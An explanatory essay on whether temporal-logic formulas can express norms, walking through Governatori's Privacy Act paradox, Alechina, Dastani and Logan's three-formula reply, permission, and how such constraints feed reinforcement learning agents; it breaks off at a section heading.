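# Why temporal-logic constraints are not full norms: violation, permission and reparation

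## What does a temporal formula say, and what does a norm say?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. Its formulas express conditions such as "the light eventually turns green" or "the car never moves while the light is red". The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and engineers use it mainly to check hardware and software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* lists the specification, formal analysis and verification of program executions among the applications of temporal logic. More recently, researchers have given such formulas to learning agents to tell a robot or a simulated car what to do and what to avoid.

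Much of what people want an agent to do and avoid comes from norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) sorts these into legal norms such as traffic law, social norms such as queuing, and ethical norms such as fairness in automated decisions. Philosophers express norms in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation, prohibition and permission. The dispute is over whether temporal logic can replace deontic logic. Critics hold that an LTL formula describes what happens but not what ought to happen. Defenders reply that LTL can specify exactly those courses of events in which nobody breaks a rule, and that this is enough to guide an agent.

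The question is older than its use in AI. Thomason (1981), in *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic*, built a logic of obligation on tense logic, the philosophers' forerunner of LTL, and had presented a first version in December 1970. Thomason thought deontic logicians were wrong to concentrate on "conditional obligation", since a proper theory of it would simply combine theories of conditionals and obligation. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, cites this work and reports that the debate had settled for a while before people working on multi-agent systems and business compliance reopened it. Governatori suspects that the success of model checking, the automatic testing of systems against temporal formulas, contributed to the revival.

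### Runs and formulas

A run is one complete sequence of states that a system passes through. (Some authors write "path" or "trace".) Each state comes with a set of atomic facts, simple statements such as "the light is red" that are true in that state. LTL formulas combine atomic facts by means of the ordinary connectives *not* (¬), *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and *if … then* (→), together with operators for time. Take a run s0, s1, s2 and so on without end. The truth conditions, which Governatori and Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give in nearly the same form, are these:

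- An atomic fact p is true of the run if p is among the facts of its first state, s0.
- X φ ("next φ") is true of the run if φ is true of the shorter run that starts at s1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true of the run if ψ is true from some state onwards, counting s0, and φ is true from each of the states before that one.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is true of the run if φ is true from at least one state, counting s0.
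- G φ ("always φ") is true of the run if φ is true from every state, counting s0.

Only X and U need their own definitions. F φ abbreviates "true until φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds if its negation never does.

A car reaches a red light, rolls a little too far, stops, waits, and drives off on green. Here *red* means "the light is red" and *stop* means "the car is standing still".

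| State | *red* | *stop* | *red → stop* |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | true | false | false |
| s1 | true | true | true |
| s2 | true | true | true |
| s3 and all later states | false | false | true |

The formula F *stop* is true of this run, because the car stands still at s1. One such state is enough.

The formula G(*red → stop*) means "whenever the light is red, the car is standing still". It is false, despite the car's good behaviour at s1 and s2, because G requires the conditional to hold at every state and it fails at s0.

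The formula X(*stop* U ¬*red*) is true. The X moves the starting point to s1, and from there the car stands still until the light is no longer red, at s3. Without the X the formula would be false, since at s0 the light is red and the car is still moving. If the light stayed red forever, *stop* U ¬*red* would be false even if the car never moved again, because U requires its second part to become true at some point. LTL's "weak until" is also satisfied if the first part holds forever.

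Real tasks end, and so do most training episodes. LTLf is the version of LTL for runs with a last state. The operators keep their meanings, except that "always" now means "up to the last state" and "eventually" means "by the last state". "Next" is more complicated because the last state has no next state. The usual solution is to have two operators. Ordinary "next φ" is false at the last state, whatever φ is, while "weak next φ" is always true there. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) also adopts this solution in a related logic. At the last state, "it is not the case that next p" is therefore true and "next, not p" is false, though the two are equivalent on endless runs. If the car's run ends at s3, the three verdicts above stay the same.

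Whether a run is finite also affects when a formula can be refuted. On an endless run, F *stop* cannot be refuted at any point, because a car that has not stopped yet could still stop later. On a finite run, F *stop* is false if the car has not stopped by the last state.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

In deontic logic the basic operator is obligation. O(p) means that p is obligatory. A prohibition is an obligation of the opposite, so O(¬p) means that p is forbidden. (Many papers write F for "forbidden". Here F always means "eventually".)

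Logicians have long noticed that obligation resembles necessity. Something is possible if its opposite is not necessary, and on the traditional scheme something is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces such comparisons back at least to tenth-century Islamic thought. But the analogy breaks down because p must be true if it is necessary, whereas it can be obligatory and still false, since people break rules.

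Most rules apply only under some condition. The notation O(p|q) means "when q is true, p is obligatory", so the traffic rule is O(*stop*|*red*). When the light is red, one can generally infer the plain obligation O(*stop*), which logicians call factual detachment. Neufeld and colleagues say that a state violates O(p|q) if q is true in it and p is not, and that a run complies if it contains no such state.

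Permission can be weak or strong. An act p is weakly permitted when it is not prohibited, meaning that its opposite is not obligatory. Driving on at a green light is permitted in this sense if no rule forbids it. A strong permission is explicit and makes an exception to a prohibition or obligation that would otherwise apply, as when the law lets an ambulance on call pass a red light. Soldà and colleagues use different notation for the two. Explicit permission to park guarantees that there is no prohibition on parking, whereas a lack of evidence for a prohibition guarantees much less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, before any statute dealt with websites that store people's search data, the practice may well have been neither explicitly allowed nor explicitly forbidden.

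Philosophers have long questioned whether norms can be true or false. An official who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" can create a permission by saying so. A passer-by who uses the same words reports a permission that already exists, and the report can be mistaken. Many philosophers conclude that only the report, the "normative proposition", has a truth value. On that view, no formula could be identical to a norm. This weakens the case for LTL less than it might seem to, because whether a given run complies with a norm is still a question of fact.

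### When a norm applies, and when someone breaks it

Norms differ in how they spread over time. Soldà and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obligation. Someone under a punctual obligation must fulfil it at once, as soon as it arises. Their example comes from a set of pandemic rules: while you are breaking an obligation to stay in quarantine, you must not report that you are in quarantine. (This is also a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that comes into force when another obligation is violated.)

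A maintenance obligation must be met continuously over a period. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a bank customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. If the balance is negative from day 20 to day 30, the customer violates the obligation on each of those days. Prohibitions are generally maintenance obligations, since obeying one means preventing some bad state throughout the period.

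An achievement obligation must be met at least once before a deadline. For example, a customer who must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice can wait until day 20 without violating the obligation. The customer violates it only if the deadline passes with the bill unpaid.

Whether an obligation survives a missed deadline depends on the purpose of the rule. A customer who misses a payment deadline still owes the money, so the obligation persists until the customer pays. A baker's obligation to deliver a wedding cake before the party lapses once the guests have gone home, because nobody has any use for the cake by then. Governatori and colleagues attribute this difference to conventions about the goal behind the deadline. Both rules have the form "do this before that", so a formula that records only whether the act came in time would not distinguish between them.

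### The contrast

The formula G(*red → stop*) is only true or false of a whole run, and it is false of the car's run in the example. The norm O(*stop*|*red*) can be assessed at each state. The car violates it at s0 and obeys it at s1 and s2, where it is still in force. At s3 the light is green and the norm does not apply. The formula is also false of the run of a second car that drives through s0, s1 and s2 without stopping. Under the norm, however, the first car commits one violation and then complies, while the second commits three.

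A temporal formula is true or false of a run, while a norm classifies conduct as right or wrong and continues to do so after someone has disobeyed it. Governatori explains the difference in terms of consistency. When a system breaks an ordinary constraint, two statements in its description contradict each other, whereas breaking an obligation creates an illegal situation but no contradiction.

So far, the contrast is only between a norm and one formula's single verdict on a whole run. Evaluating *red → stop* at each state separately, as the last column of the table does, also gives the longer story about the car, and G(*red → stop*) is true when evaluated from s1 onwards. The contrast leaves open what more elaborate formulas could do.

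### Describing, testing and constraining

Part of the difficulty is that people use the same formula for different purposes. Suppose a manufacturer builds a car whose brakes lock whenever the light is red. The formula G(*red → stop*) then *describes* the car. If somebody films the car rolling through a red light, the description was wrong, and we should withdraw it.

An engineer may instead use the formula to test a design. According to a University of Toronto introduction to the subject, the test is whether the specification allows every behaviour of the system. If even one run falsifies the formula, the design fails, and the engineer repairs the design and keeps the formula.

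We can also use the formula to *constrain* an agent whose behaviour is still open. An algorithm then looks for a way of acting that makes the formula true, or a component called a shield blocks actions that are likely to make it false. If the agent rolls through a red light anyway, the formula is false of the run, as it would be in the other two cases. But here we also want to say that the agent did something wrong, and perhaps that it should still stop at the next light.

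A formula has the same truth conditions in all three jobs, but the jobs differ in what people do when it is false. Governatori accepts that temporal logic can model the sequences of states that agents and business processes pass through, but objects to how it is used for norms. In the compliance work that Governatori criticises, researchers write both the behaviour and the norms as temporal formulas and count the agent as compliant if the whole set is consistent. A violation then appears as a contradiction, which it was not supposed to be. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the logic itself is flawed or only this way of using it.

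### How a learning agent comes in

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. A *labelled* MDP also attaches to every state the atomic facts that are true in it. The agent typically starts out knowing neither the probabilities nor the rewards. It tries an action, receives a reward, observes the new state, and revises its estimate of the action's long-run reward. The agent ends up with a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim of training is a policy with the highest possible expected total reward.

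Suppose a simulated car receives 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for every step on the way, so it loses 2 points if it waits two steps at a red light. If red lights affect its score in no other way, the highest-scoring policy is to drive through them. Alcaraz compares such an agent to Pinocchio without Jiminy Cricket, a puppet that does whatever brings a reward.

The labels connect this machinery to temporal logic. The agent produces a run as it moves, and because every state is labelled with atomic facts, any LTL formula over those facts is true or false of that run. As Neufeld and colleagues explain, learning to satisfy a formula means learning a policy that maximizes the probability that the run makes the formula true. That probability may be less than one, because what happens also depends on the environment.

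*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the agent's norms separate from its mission instead of putting them into the reward. It argues that designing a reward to balance obligations and permissions is "full of pitfalls" and that they need to be specified more abstractly.

Any method that reads norms off labels is also limited because labels record facts about states, while many norms are about actions. Neufeld and colleagues consider an algorithm that goes through the possible sets of labels and lists those that violate a norm. Given an obligation to stop at a red light, it lists a red-light state as a violation if stopping is an action and so has no label, even though a car that brakes there does nothing wrong. Given a prohibition on drinking while driving, it makes the opposite mistake and does not list the state in which someone is driving,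 even though a driver who drinks there violates the norm. The example of the car at the light avoids the problem only because "standing still" counts as a fact about the state. Neufeld and colleagues address the problem by adding a description of each action to the algorithm, including the conditions under which the agent can perform it and the conditions that result.

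## Does "always p" mean that p is obligatory?

The labels on an agent's states supply facts, but someone still has to translate the norms into formulas about those facts. The obvious translation uses G p ("always p") for "p is obligatory" and G ¬p for "p is forbidden". Governatori applied it to a small statute and found that it classified a clear offence as lawful. Defenders of LTL accept this result but attribute it to the translation rather than to the logic.

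### A Privacy Act in three sections

The statute is fictional, but Governatori based it on the Australian Privacy Principles, which contain sections with the same logical structure. In paraphrase:

1. Nobody may collect personal information, except on the authority of a court order.
2. Someone who has collected personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information, except those who are permitted to collect personal information.

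The Act defines the two kinds of information so that they do not overlap.

Suppose a firm without a court order collects some personal information and, at the same time, some medical information. It notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. The firm has still not complied with the Act. Section 2 excuses it for collecting the personal information but does not permit the collection, since a permitted collection would have been legal and needed no excuse. The firm therefore never had the permission that Section 3 requires, so collecting the medical information was an offence, and the Act offers no defence for it.

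Governatori put the Act and the case to about a dozen legal professionals, among them corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors. All agreed without hesitation that the medical collection was illegal. Governatori calls this a "pseudo empirical validation", because only a court, or some other body with the power to interpret such an act, could settle the point. The lawyers judged only the Act and the case, so their answer is no evidence for or against any particular way of writing the Act in logic. The defenders of LTL also count the medical collection as a violation, so the case itself is not in dispute.

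Four letters abbreviate the facts:

- A: the firm collects personal information.
- B: the firm destroys the personal information before accessing it.
- C: a court order authorises the collection of personal information.
- D: the firm collects medical information.

The Act then sorts situations as follows.

| Situation | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| C | compliant |
| ¬C, A, B | weakly compliant: the firm violated the prohibition of A and compensated for it |
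| ¬C, A, ¬B | not compliant: the firm violated the prohibition of A and did not compensate for it |
| ¬C, D | not compliant: the firm violated the prohibition of D |
| ¬C, ¬A, ¬D | compliant |

A firm is weakly compliant when it has broken a norm but met the obligation that makes up for the breach. The firm in the example broke the norm on personal information and then made up for it. But it also collected medical information (D) without a court order (¬C), and nothing else the firm does can make a situation with both compliant.

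Between the English text and the temporal formulas, Governatori puts an intermediate version that still uses the vocabulary of norms:

- A is forbidden. If A is forbidden and A happens, B is obligatory.
- If C, then A is permitted.
- D is forbidden.
- If A is permitted, then D is permitted.

The duty to destroy depends on a violation ("A is forbidden and A happens") and not just on A, since otherwise a firm with a court order would have to destroy information that it may have a mandate to keep. The condition in the last line is the normative status of another act, rather than a fact like C.

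### From the Act to four formulas

Since prohibitions are generally maintenance obligations, G ¬A, "A never happens", looks like a fair rendering of "A is forbidden".

Translating obligation as G also determines how permission is translated. In the weak sense, A is permitted if ¬A is not obligatory. If "¬A is obligatory" becomes G ¬A, then "A is permitted" becomes ¬G ¬A, which in LTL is equivalent to F A, "A eventually happens". Formally, G and F are related in the same way as obligation and permission. Most deontic logics also accept that whatever is obligatory is permitted, and LTL has a matching law, since G p implies F p.

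Governatori notes a difficulty here but postpones it. An achievement obligation, such as the duty to pay an invoice at some point, also seems to require F. F *pay* would then represent both "the customer must pay" and "the customer may pay".

A line-by-line translation of the intermediate version gives G ¬A, (G ¬A ∧ A) → G B, C → F A, G ¬D, and F A → F D. If there is a court order, this first translation leads to two contradictions. C → F A yields F A, which contradicts G ¬A, and F A then yields F D, which contradicts G ¬D. The permissions in the Act are strong permissions, meaning exceptions to the prohibitions, but the translation treats rule and exception as if both always applied. Governatori fixes this by making each prohibition conditional on its exception not applying. G ¬A becomes ¬C → G ¬A, and G ¬D becomes ¬F A → G ¬D, which is equivalent to G ¬A → G ¬D because ¬F A is equivalent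 to G ¬A.

The other breakdown involves the formula G ¬A ∧ A, which was supposed to mean that the prohibition is in force and the firm has violated it. But G covers the present state as well as later ones, so G ¬A implies that A is false now, and the formula is a contradiction. An ordinary legal situation, in which someone breaks a rule that applies to them, is therefore logically impossible, and a clause that depends on it can never apply. For this one clause Governatori introduces a connective, ⊗, such that ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens then or later.

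The final version has four formulas:

- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B). Without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, and destroying it compensates.
- N2: C → F A. With a court order, collecting personal information is permitted.
- N3: G ¬A → G ¬D. If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information.
- N4: F A → F D. If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information.

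The English sentences give the intended meaning. A firm counts as compliant if all four formulas are true from every state of its run.

### The run that passes

In the disputed run there is never a court order. At t1 the firm collects both kinds of information, so A and D are true. At t2 it destroys the personal information, so B is true. After that it collects nothing more. Here are the four formulas, evaluated from t1:

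| Formula | "If" part | "Then" part | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | true | true, because B at t2 follows A at t1 | true |
| N2: C → F A | false | true | true |
| N3: G ¬A → G ¬D | false, because of A at t1 | false, because of D at t1 | true |
| N4: F A → F D | true | true | true |

A and D are false from t2 onwards, and all four formulas remain true. By this test the firm has complied, even though at t1 it collected medical information without a court order, which the Act forbids.

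N3 is the formula that should have detected the offence. Its "if" part, G ¬A, is meant to express that collecting personal information is forbidden, but it actually expresses that the firm never collects any. If the firm always obeys the prohibition, both are true. Once the firm collects personal information, the prohibition is still in force but G ¬A is false. The prohibition of D, which depends on the prohibition of A, then no longer follows from N3, so the firm escapes it by violating the prohibition of A.

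N3 causes the trouble without help from N2 or N4. Hashmi (2015), in *Evaluating Business Process Compliance Management Frameworks*, a doctoral thesis that Governatori supervised, rebuilt the example in COMPAS, a framework for checking business processes. COMPAS users choose patterns such as "A is absent", and each pattern has a translation into LTL. The Act comes out as two formulas:

- G(C ∨ (G ¬A ∨ F(A ∧ F B)))
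- G(F A ∨ G ¬D)

The formula containing D is N3 rewritten and required at every state. Hashmi then describes a process that collects personal information, collects medical information, and then destroys the personal information. Without a court order, collecting the medical information is illegal, yet the process satisfies both formulas. But COMPAS has no pattern for permission, so Hashmi had to supply one, and chose F A for the same reason as before. The experiment shows that the same mistake persists in the pattern language of an existing framework.

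In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) asked whether temporal logic is suitable for checking business processes against norms. They gave an example in which LTL leads to a result that conflicts with the legal understanding.

The four formulas have another problem, which Governatori does not pursue. N3 and N4 together make F A and F D equivalent, so the firm collects personal information at some time if and only if it collects medical information at some time. Governatori notes this in a footnote and calls it harmless for the purpose of the paper. It doesn't affect the paradox, but it counts against the formulas. Suppose a firm illegally collects personal information, destroys it unread, and never collects medical information. Under the Act, the firm is weakly compliant. Under N4, it is not compliant at all, because F A is true and F D is false. It would have complied with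 N4 if it had also committed the offence of collecting medical information.

### Three formulas instead of four

In a short note, *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) respond to the growing use of the Privacy Act paradox as an argument against using temporal logic for norms in general. They argue that the paradox shows only that one cannot translate "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true", and that this was to be expected. Both sides therefore agree that "always p" does not mean that p is obligatory.

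They argue that N2 should mean that a firm with a court order may collect personal information, but it means that the firm will collect it. N4 should mean that collecting medical information is not a violation whenever collecting personal information is not a violation. Instead, it means that a firm that is going to collect personal information is also going to collect medical information. N3 should extend the prohibition of A to D, but if A happens, N3 is true whether or not D happens. They object less to N1, which resembles a condition they use themselves, except that N1 has to be true of every run.

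Alechina and colleagues describe the runs that would count as compliant under the Act as a whole, instead of looking for a formula to match each norm.

- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every state there is a court order, or the firm collects neither kind of information.
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). At least once the firm collects personal information without a court order, each such collection is followed by destruction, and the firm never collects medical information without a court order.
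- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))). At some state without a court order the firm collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys.

We may call the formula for full compliance a compliance specification, meaning a formula that is true of exactly those runs that violate no norm in a given set. Here, "weakly compliant" excludes fully compliant runs, and "violating" excludes violations that the firm has made up for.

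Alechina and colleagues state that the three formulas divide up all possible runs, so that each run satisfies exactly one of them. This follows from the definitions. A run is not violating if, in every state without a court order, D is false and, when A is true, B is true in that state or a later one. These two conditions are the last two parts of the formula for weak compliance, so a run is violating exactly when it fails at least one of them. A run that is not violating is weakly compliant if the firm ever collects personal information without a court order, because F(¬C ∧ A) is then true. Otherwise, A and D are both false in every state without a court order, and the run is fully compliant.

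The disputed run is violating because at t1 there is no court order and D is true. It also satisfies F(¬C ∧ A) and G((¬C ∧ A) → F B), so the destruction at t2 still counts in the firm's favour for the personal information. The only condition for weak compliance that the run fails is G(¬C → ¬D).

That part of the formula, G(¬C → ¬D), does what N3, G ¬A → G ¬D, was meant to do, which is to express Section 3. It repairs N3 by changing the condition. N3's condition concerns the firm's own conduct, so the firm can make it false by misbehaving. The new condition is the lack of a court order, which remains a fact however the firm behaves.

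A few simple runs, including some of the awkward cases, show how differently the two approaches perform. N1 to N4 are evaluated from t1.

| Run | Under the Act | N1 to N4 | Three formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No court order; A and D at t1, B at t2 | not compliant | all true | violating |
| No court order; A at t1, B at t2, never D | weakly compliant | N4 false | weakly compliant |
| No court order; D at t1, never A | not compliant | N3 false | violating |
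| Court order at t1; the firm collects nothing | compliant | N2 false | fully compliant |
| Court order at t3 only; A and D at t3, never B | compliant | N1 false | fully compliant |

Of these five runs, N1 to N4 classify only the third correctly. The run with the unused court order is perhaps the oddest. Because N2 requires collection wherever C is true, a firm with a permanent court order would have to keep collecting personal information for ever to comply. The last run shows a fault in N1 unrelated to permission. If there is no court order at t1, N1 rules out collecting and keeping personal information at any later time, even if a court has authorised it by then.

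Alechina and colleagues name two weaknesses of the three formulas in a footnote. First, B crudely treats "destroyed before accessing" as a fact about one state, when it describes a stretch of time. One could write ¬*read* U *destroyed* instead, but they kept B to make comparison with the original easier. Second, F B sets no deadline, so a firm could hold illegally collected information for fifty years and still count as weakly compliant because it destroyed the information in the end.

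The missing deadline would make it harder to monitor a firm while it operates. In the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), the same three authors describe a way to evaluate a norm on an unfinished run. The run so far satisfies the norm if every possible continuation does, and violates it if no continuation satisfies it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Under this method, an illegal medical collection would count as a violation of the Privacy Act at once. A failure to destroy personal information would stay inconclusive for as long as the firm existed, because the firm might still destroy it, just as the car might still stop. Replacing F B with a stricter formula, such as one that requires destruction by the next state, would solve this. LTL can easily express such a requirement, so the problem comes from a simplification that both sides made.

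### Who has done the reasoning?

Governatori anticipated such a reply and grants in the paper's conclusion that the paradox defeats only "a particular formalisation" and that LTL as such may be able to represent the scenario. One could go through all possible runs, pick out those that breach no norm, and construct formulas from them. But Governatori considers this "*ex post*" procedure useless because humans must first work out which norms hold at which times and which runs violate them. Also, if they derive the formulas from the system under test, the test is uninformative because it always comes out positive.

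Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the Act, so a firm's conduct can fail the test, as the disputed run does. The worry about empty tests therefore does not apply to their work. It would apply if they had looked at how a particular firm operates, marked its acceptable runs, and fitted a formula to them.

The point about human reasoning is harder to dismiss. Section 3 makes the legality of collecting medical information depend on a *permission* to collect personal information, but that permission doesn't appear in any of the three formulas. Alechina and colleagues saw that under Section 1 the permission exists exactly when there is a court order, so they wrote C in its place. This inference is correct, but they made it themselves before applying the logic.

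The temporal version is harder to amend when the law changes. Suppose Parliament amends Section 1 so that a firm may also collect personal information with the consent of the person concerned. In Governatori's intermediate version, one adds the line "if the person consents, A is permitted", and the existing line "if A is permitted, then D is permitted" extends the exception to medical information. In the temporal version, C occurs six times across the three formulas, and somebody has to replace each occurrence with "C or consent". That person must also realise that the amendment affects medical information, which it does not mention. If they overlook the occurrence in G(¬C → ¬D), some runs no longer fall into any of the three classes. An engineer could guard against this by defining a label for "collection of personal information is permitted" and using it throughout, but somebody would still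 have to write the normative reasoning into the label's definition.

Governatori's route from the Act to the intermediate version also required human judgement. Someone had to decide that "a defence against the illegal collection" means compensation for a violation rather than permission, and that the permissions override the prohibitions. People have to interpret the statute whichever formal language they use. But the rules in the intermediate version can still be used to derive what is forbidden in a given situation, whereas the three formulas contain only the result of that derivation, which can then be compared with a run.

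Hashmi turns the objection into one about scale. If an expert could list by hand which obligations are in force at each state of a process, nobody would need a logical representation of the regulations. But for a real, medium-sized process with about 40 tasks, the list would have to cover more than 25,000 states and over 100 obligations. Deciding each obligation separately at every state would take some 2.5 million decisions.

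This is a decisive objection to a state-by-state list, but the three formulas are not such a list, and G(¬C → ¬D) covers 25,000 states as easily as two. Checking it on a large system is also feasible. According to the survey in the Journal of Applied Logics, the practical method for LTL takes time that grows linearly with the size of the system, though exponentially with the length of the formula. The hundred obligations are a more serious problem for a defender of LTL. If they are independent of one another, an engineer can write and check a formula for each. But where the condition of one obligation is the status of another, as in Section 3, a person has to trace the dependence back to plain facts before there is anything to check. The amount of work depends on how heavily the regulations depend on one another, not on the number of states.

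Governatori's remaining answer concerns permission. He accepts that an operator suited to achievement obligations is the wrong tool for permissions, but argues that F is the natural choice if a permission is the lack of an obligation to the contrary. If F is unacceptable, he argues, LTL has no way to express permissions, and a formalism without permissions cannot represent the vast majority of real legal norms. This is a good argument against anyone who wants each norm to have its own LTL formula. Alechina and colleagues instead need a formula for the runs in which the firm does something wrong, and a permitted act affects that formula only by not being a violation. Governatori also notes that the same paradox arises in Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known logic of obligation, which counts against blaming LTL in particular.

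Later statements have not moved the two sides much closer. In their survey *Norm specification and verification in multi-agent systems* (2018), Alechina, Logan and Dastani repeat the reply of 2016 almost word for word, as part of a more general view that norms are conditions on runs. LTL can define either the runs that obey a norm or those that violate it, and each definition is the negation of the other. For the Privacy Act, negating the formula for violating runs gives a formula that covers both the fully and the weakly compliant runs, so a further formula is needed to distinguish them. The authors suggest that one might regard weak compliance as a small violation that deserves a small sanction.

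The survey in the Journal of Applied Logics does not address the objection that humans have already done the reasoning, but it contains part of an answer. It defines a class of conditional norms, each with a condition, a required or forbidden state, a deadline and a sanction. A general template, written in a version of LTL that can also refer to the past, turns any obligation of this class into a formula for its violation. Filling in the template takes no legal insight, so a program could do this part of the translation from norms to temporal formulas. But the template accepts only combinations of atomic facts as conditions. A condition such as "unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information" does not fit until somebody replaces the permission with the facts that give rise to it.

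In the abstract of a talk given in 2017 or later, Governatori argues that temporal logic either fails to capture some aspects of normative reasoning or captures them but produces outcomes that conflict with the expected legal ones. The three formulas for the Privacy Act avoid conflicting outcomes, since they agree with every row of Governatori's own table, but they do so by omitting any counterpart to the word "permitted" in Section 3.

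## Can a temporal formula express a permission?

Governatori translated "A is permitted" as F A, while Alechina and colleagues dealt with the Privacy Act without translating its permissions. A rule simpler than any in the Act shows why F A fails as a translation and is hard to replace.

### What "eventually" gets wrong

Suppose a sign allows drivers to park in a street, and we translate it as F *park* ("the driver eventually parks"). The formula is false of a driver who passes through without parking, although that driver has done nothing wrong. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is allowed to enter a room but stays outside. That person has not used the permission, but has not violated it either.

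Now suppose the council takes the sign down and forbids parking. A driver who parks there anyway makes F *park* true.

| | The driver parks | The driver does not park |
|---|---|---|
| Parking is permitted | F *park* is true | F *park* is false |
| Parking is forbidden | F *park* is true | F *park* is false |

The truth of the formula depends only on the column, while the legal status of parking depends only on the row.

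No run violates the permission. As Neufeld and colleagues put it, "permissions are not violable". A formula for the runs that comply with a permission would therefore be true of every run, like *park* ∨ ¬*park*. Every policy satisfies such a formula with certainty, so an agent can learn nothing from it. The same formula would also fit any other permission, so nobody could tell from it whether the council had allowed parking or busking.

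This may not matter much for weak permission, which an engineer can represent by leaving out the prohibition. Leaving something out is not enough for strong permission, to which *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) gives a separate operator. Suppose the street has a general parking ban, G ¬*park*, from which residents are exempt. The exemption should make runs in which a resident parks compliant, but joining a second LTL formula to the first with "and" can only remove compliant runs. Whatever φ is, G ¬*park* ∧ φ is false of every run in which a resident parks, so the engineer has to change the ban itself.

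### Possible and allowed

Whether a driver is permitted to park in the street depends on how the law treats parking there, even if the driver never does it. A run contains only what actually happens. If the driver goes straight home, the run has no state in which the car is parked in the street, so it contains nothing that could count as permitted or forbidden parking.

F still does not express a permission when we consider several runs at once. Governatori defines a formula as true in a *state* if it is true of every run that starts there. Under this definition, F *park* is true in a state only if the driver eventually parks in every possible future. The formula then means that parking is inevitable, not optional.

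Branching-time logics are better suited to options. Their formulas describe a tree of possible futures, so they can express "there is a future in which p happens". This is true of the driver who could have parked but went home, which solves the problem of the unused permission. However, a possible action is not always a permitted one. A car at a red light can usually drive on, so there is a future in which it does, even though the law forbids it. Conversely, an ambulance on call is permitted to pass the red light even if its engine has failed and it cannot move.

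What is missing is a way to mark some of the alternatives as acceptable. In standard deontic logic, according to *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), "φ is permitted" means that φ is true in at least one perfect world. Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues (2025), in *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators*, define possibility and permission side by side, which makes the difference easy to see. They give each state a finite list of explicit allowances along with its facts. One state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every allowance on the list that the other satisfies. Then:

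- φ is *possible* if at least one of the states under consideration satisfies φ.
- φ is *permitted* if at least one of the best states under consideration satisfies φ.

Suppose the car stands still in one state and drives on in another, and "the car stands still" is the only allowance. Both standing still and driving on are possible. Only the first state satisfies the allowance, so it is the only best state, and driving on is not permitted. The two definitions differ only in the word "best", and which states are best depends on the list of allowances and can't be determined from a list of physical possibilities.

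One could try to supply the missing information by labelling each state as legal or not and reading "p is permitted" as "there is a legal state in which p is true". But suppose a firm collects personal information without a court order and then destroys it unread, which leaves it in a situation that the Privacy Act still tolerates. If that situation is labelled legal, the firm collects personal information without a court order in a legal state, so the collection counts as permitted. By Section 3, the firm may then collect medical information too, and the paradox returns. Governatori traces the paradox to this step and conjectures that it recurs in every logic that treats an act as permitted when it occurs in at least one "somehow" legal state. Reserving the label for states free of any violation would block the step, but someone would still have to work out from the norms which states those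 are.

### Two ways to represent a norm

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) calls LTL "inadequate" for distinguishing how an agent behaves from how it should behave, and uses a deontic logic instead. Whether that verdict is fair depends on which of two things one expects of a formula. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish an *explicit* representation, which is an LTL operator that behaves as obligation does, from an *implicit* one, which is a compliance specification. On their account, Governatori was looking for an explicit representation, while Alechina and colleagues supplied an implicit one.

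For a single obligation O(p|q), the compliance specification is G(q → p). This formula picks out the runs on which nobody breaks the rule. Neufeld and colleagues stress that it does not mean "p is obligatory when q", and they offer a proof (Theorem 1) that an explicit representation is impossible.

Let T(p, q) be the LTL formula that supposedly translates "p is obligatory when q". It has to meet two conditions:

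1. T(p, q) directly represents the statement "p is obligatory when q".
2. A run satisfies T(p, q) if and only if it complies with O(p|q).

The proof also assumes that there is at least one obligation with which at least one run complies. This is a modest assumption, since few people would give an agent only norms that it could never keep. The argument goes as follows:

- Take such an obligation, O(p|q), and a run that complies with it. By condition 2, the run satisfies T(p, q).
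- By condition 1, the negation ¬T(p, q) should represent "p is not obligatory when q".
- But "p is not obligatory when q" is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so this run complies with it.
- Therefore the run satisfies ¬T(p, q).
- The run now satisfies both T(p, q) and ¬T(p, q), which is impossible.

Neufeld and colleagues conclude that condition 1 must be dropped. They keep condition 2, which makes a formula useful for training an agent.

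### Testing the proof

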